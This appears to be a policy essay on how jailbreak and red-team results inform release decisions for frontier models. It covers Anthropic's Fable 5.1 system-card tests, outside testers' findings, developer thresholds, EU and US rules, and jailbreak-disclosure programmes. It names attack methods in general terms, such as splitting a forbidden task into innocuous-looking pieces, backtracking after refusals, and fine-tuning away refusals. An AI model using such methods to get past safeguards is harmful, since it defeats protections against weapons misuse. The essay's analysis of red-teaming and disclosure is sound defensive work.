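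### Hosted models and released weights

A developer can repair a model after release only while it controls the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it replaced the faulty classifier within three weeks. A developer that has published a model's weights can't collect such data from the copies other people run or replace a classifier on them.

Jailbreak tests hardly matter when deciding whether to release a model's weights openly, because attackers can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model exceeds the danger threshold in tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, withholding the weights is the only reliable remedy.

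A developer can patch a hosted model after release, which weakens the case for blocking it. Some case remains, because a patch may come too late if an attacker needs only a few answers to cause harm.

### What developers' policies require

In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine included conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for dangerous abilities and required stronger safeguards once a model reached one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly barred the company from deploying a model with High capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This makes release depend on the safeguards, but the phrase doesn't specify an attacker, budget or success rate, so OpenAI has to judge what is sufficient.

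Anthropic has since changed its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. The company still uses judgement to decide whether a model has crossed one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, calls these decisions "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have reached it. That is a fair demand, because a threshold doesn't constrain anyone if nobody can say beforehand which result would stop a release.

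Developers can also offer different versions to different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone, while organisations must apply for the more permissive Mythos 5.2. A bad attack result could therefore lead a developer to limit the public version's capabilities and offer the rest to vetted users.

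### The tests behind Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, shows what a release decision draws on. The automated attacker is a language model without safeguards that imitates a human red teamer. It can detect when Fable 5.1 blocks a request and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as running ransomware in a sealed test environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

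Three outside companies, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, also attacked the cyber safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per session; eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; four exploits completed with a second model's help |
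| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

The 400 calls are a reasonable budget for an adaptive attack, since Nasr and colleagues' successful searches typically needed far fewer, though against weaker defences. But the result only compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, and FAR.AI objects that such comparisons can show improvement without showing that a model is secure. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing was also short. If a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find on average, a test of that length would miss it 93% of the time.

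Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1 had only answered requests its policy allows. In ten of the sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, which a less capable model helped complete.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be true, but it should be checked by giving the same testers the same tasks with only the weaker model. Without that comparison, the four exploits may still undermine the claim that the safeguards hold.

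Anthropic concluded that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which it defines as one that is easy to find, easy to use and effective across many tasks on a model that greatly helps attackers. Many serious jailbreaks would not meet that definition. The card's account of the robustness tests gives no success rate at which Anthropic would have held Fable 5.1 back, so the results informed its judgement without dictating the decision.

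With GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's pre-release finding led OpenAI to make a repair, and the launch went ahead.

### European and American rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets the developers who sign it set their own risk thresholds. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, has them define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must define the tiers by capability and may add other suitable measures, so they could include an attack success rate but don't have to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with their own thresholds.

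A U.S. executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but there is licensing in practice, since the government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which attack result, if any, would stop a model's release.

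Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models and safeguards so that officials can attack both before a broad release. It also wants Congress or regulators to set written rules that apply equally to all leading developers. The June episode supports that request, because Anthropic had no published standard to test against beforehand, and no reason was stated that it could respond to afterwards.

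### Who runs the tests and who hears the results

Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. The outside firms it hires can get versions of a model that are never released to the public, including some without safety training, but they depend on Anthropic for the work. Anthropic also makes the final judgment on results in its own system card, as it did on Trajectory Labs' 11 possible breaks.

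Government testers don't rely on the developer's fees, but they do need its cooperation. Even with that cooperation, the UK AI Security Institute could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Independent researchers can attack a hosted model as soon as it goes on sale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), dated a week after Fable 5's launch, describes four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. But such testing comes too late to inform the original release decision, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it can break a developer's usage rules and expose researchers to legal risk.

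How findings are handled matters most to developers who rely on fixing flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people they have accepted into a programme. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company grades their findings against criteria that participants can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

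Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks, set up after the June suspension, is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

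Non-disclosure agreements can keep a working jailbreak from helping attackers before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings after a fix or a set period. They would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers sooner. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

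In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish how long each takes to fix its flaws. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though developers can still choose not to respond.
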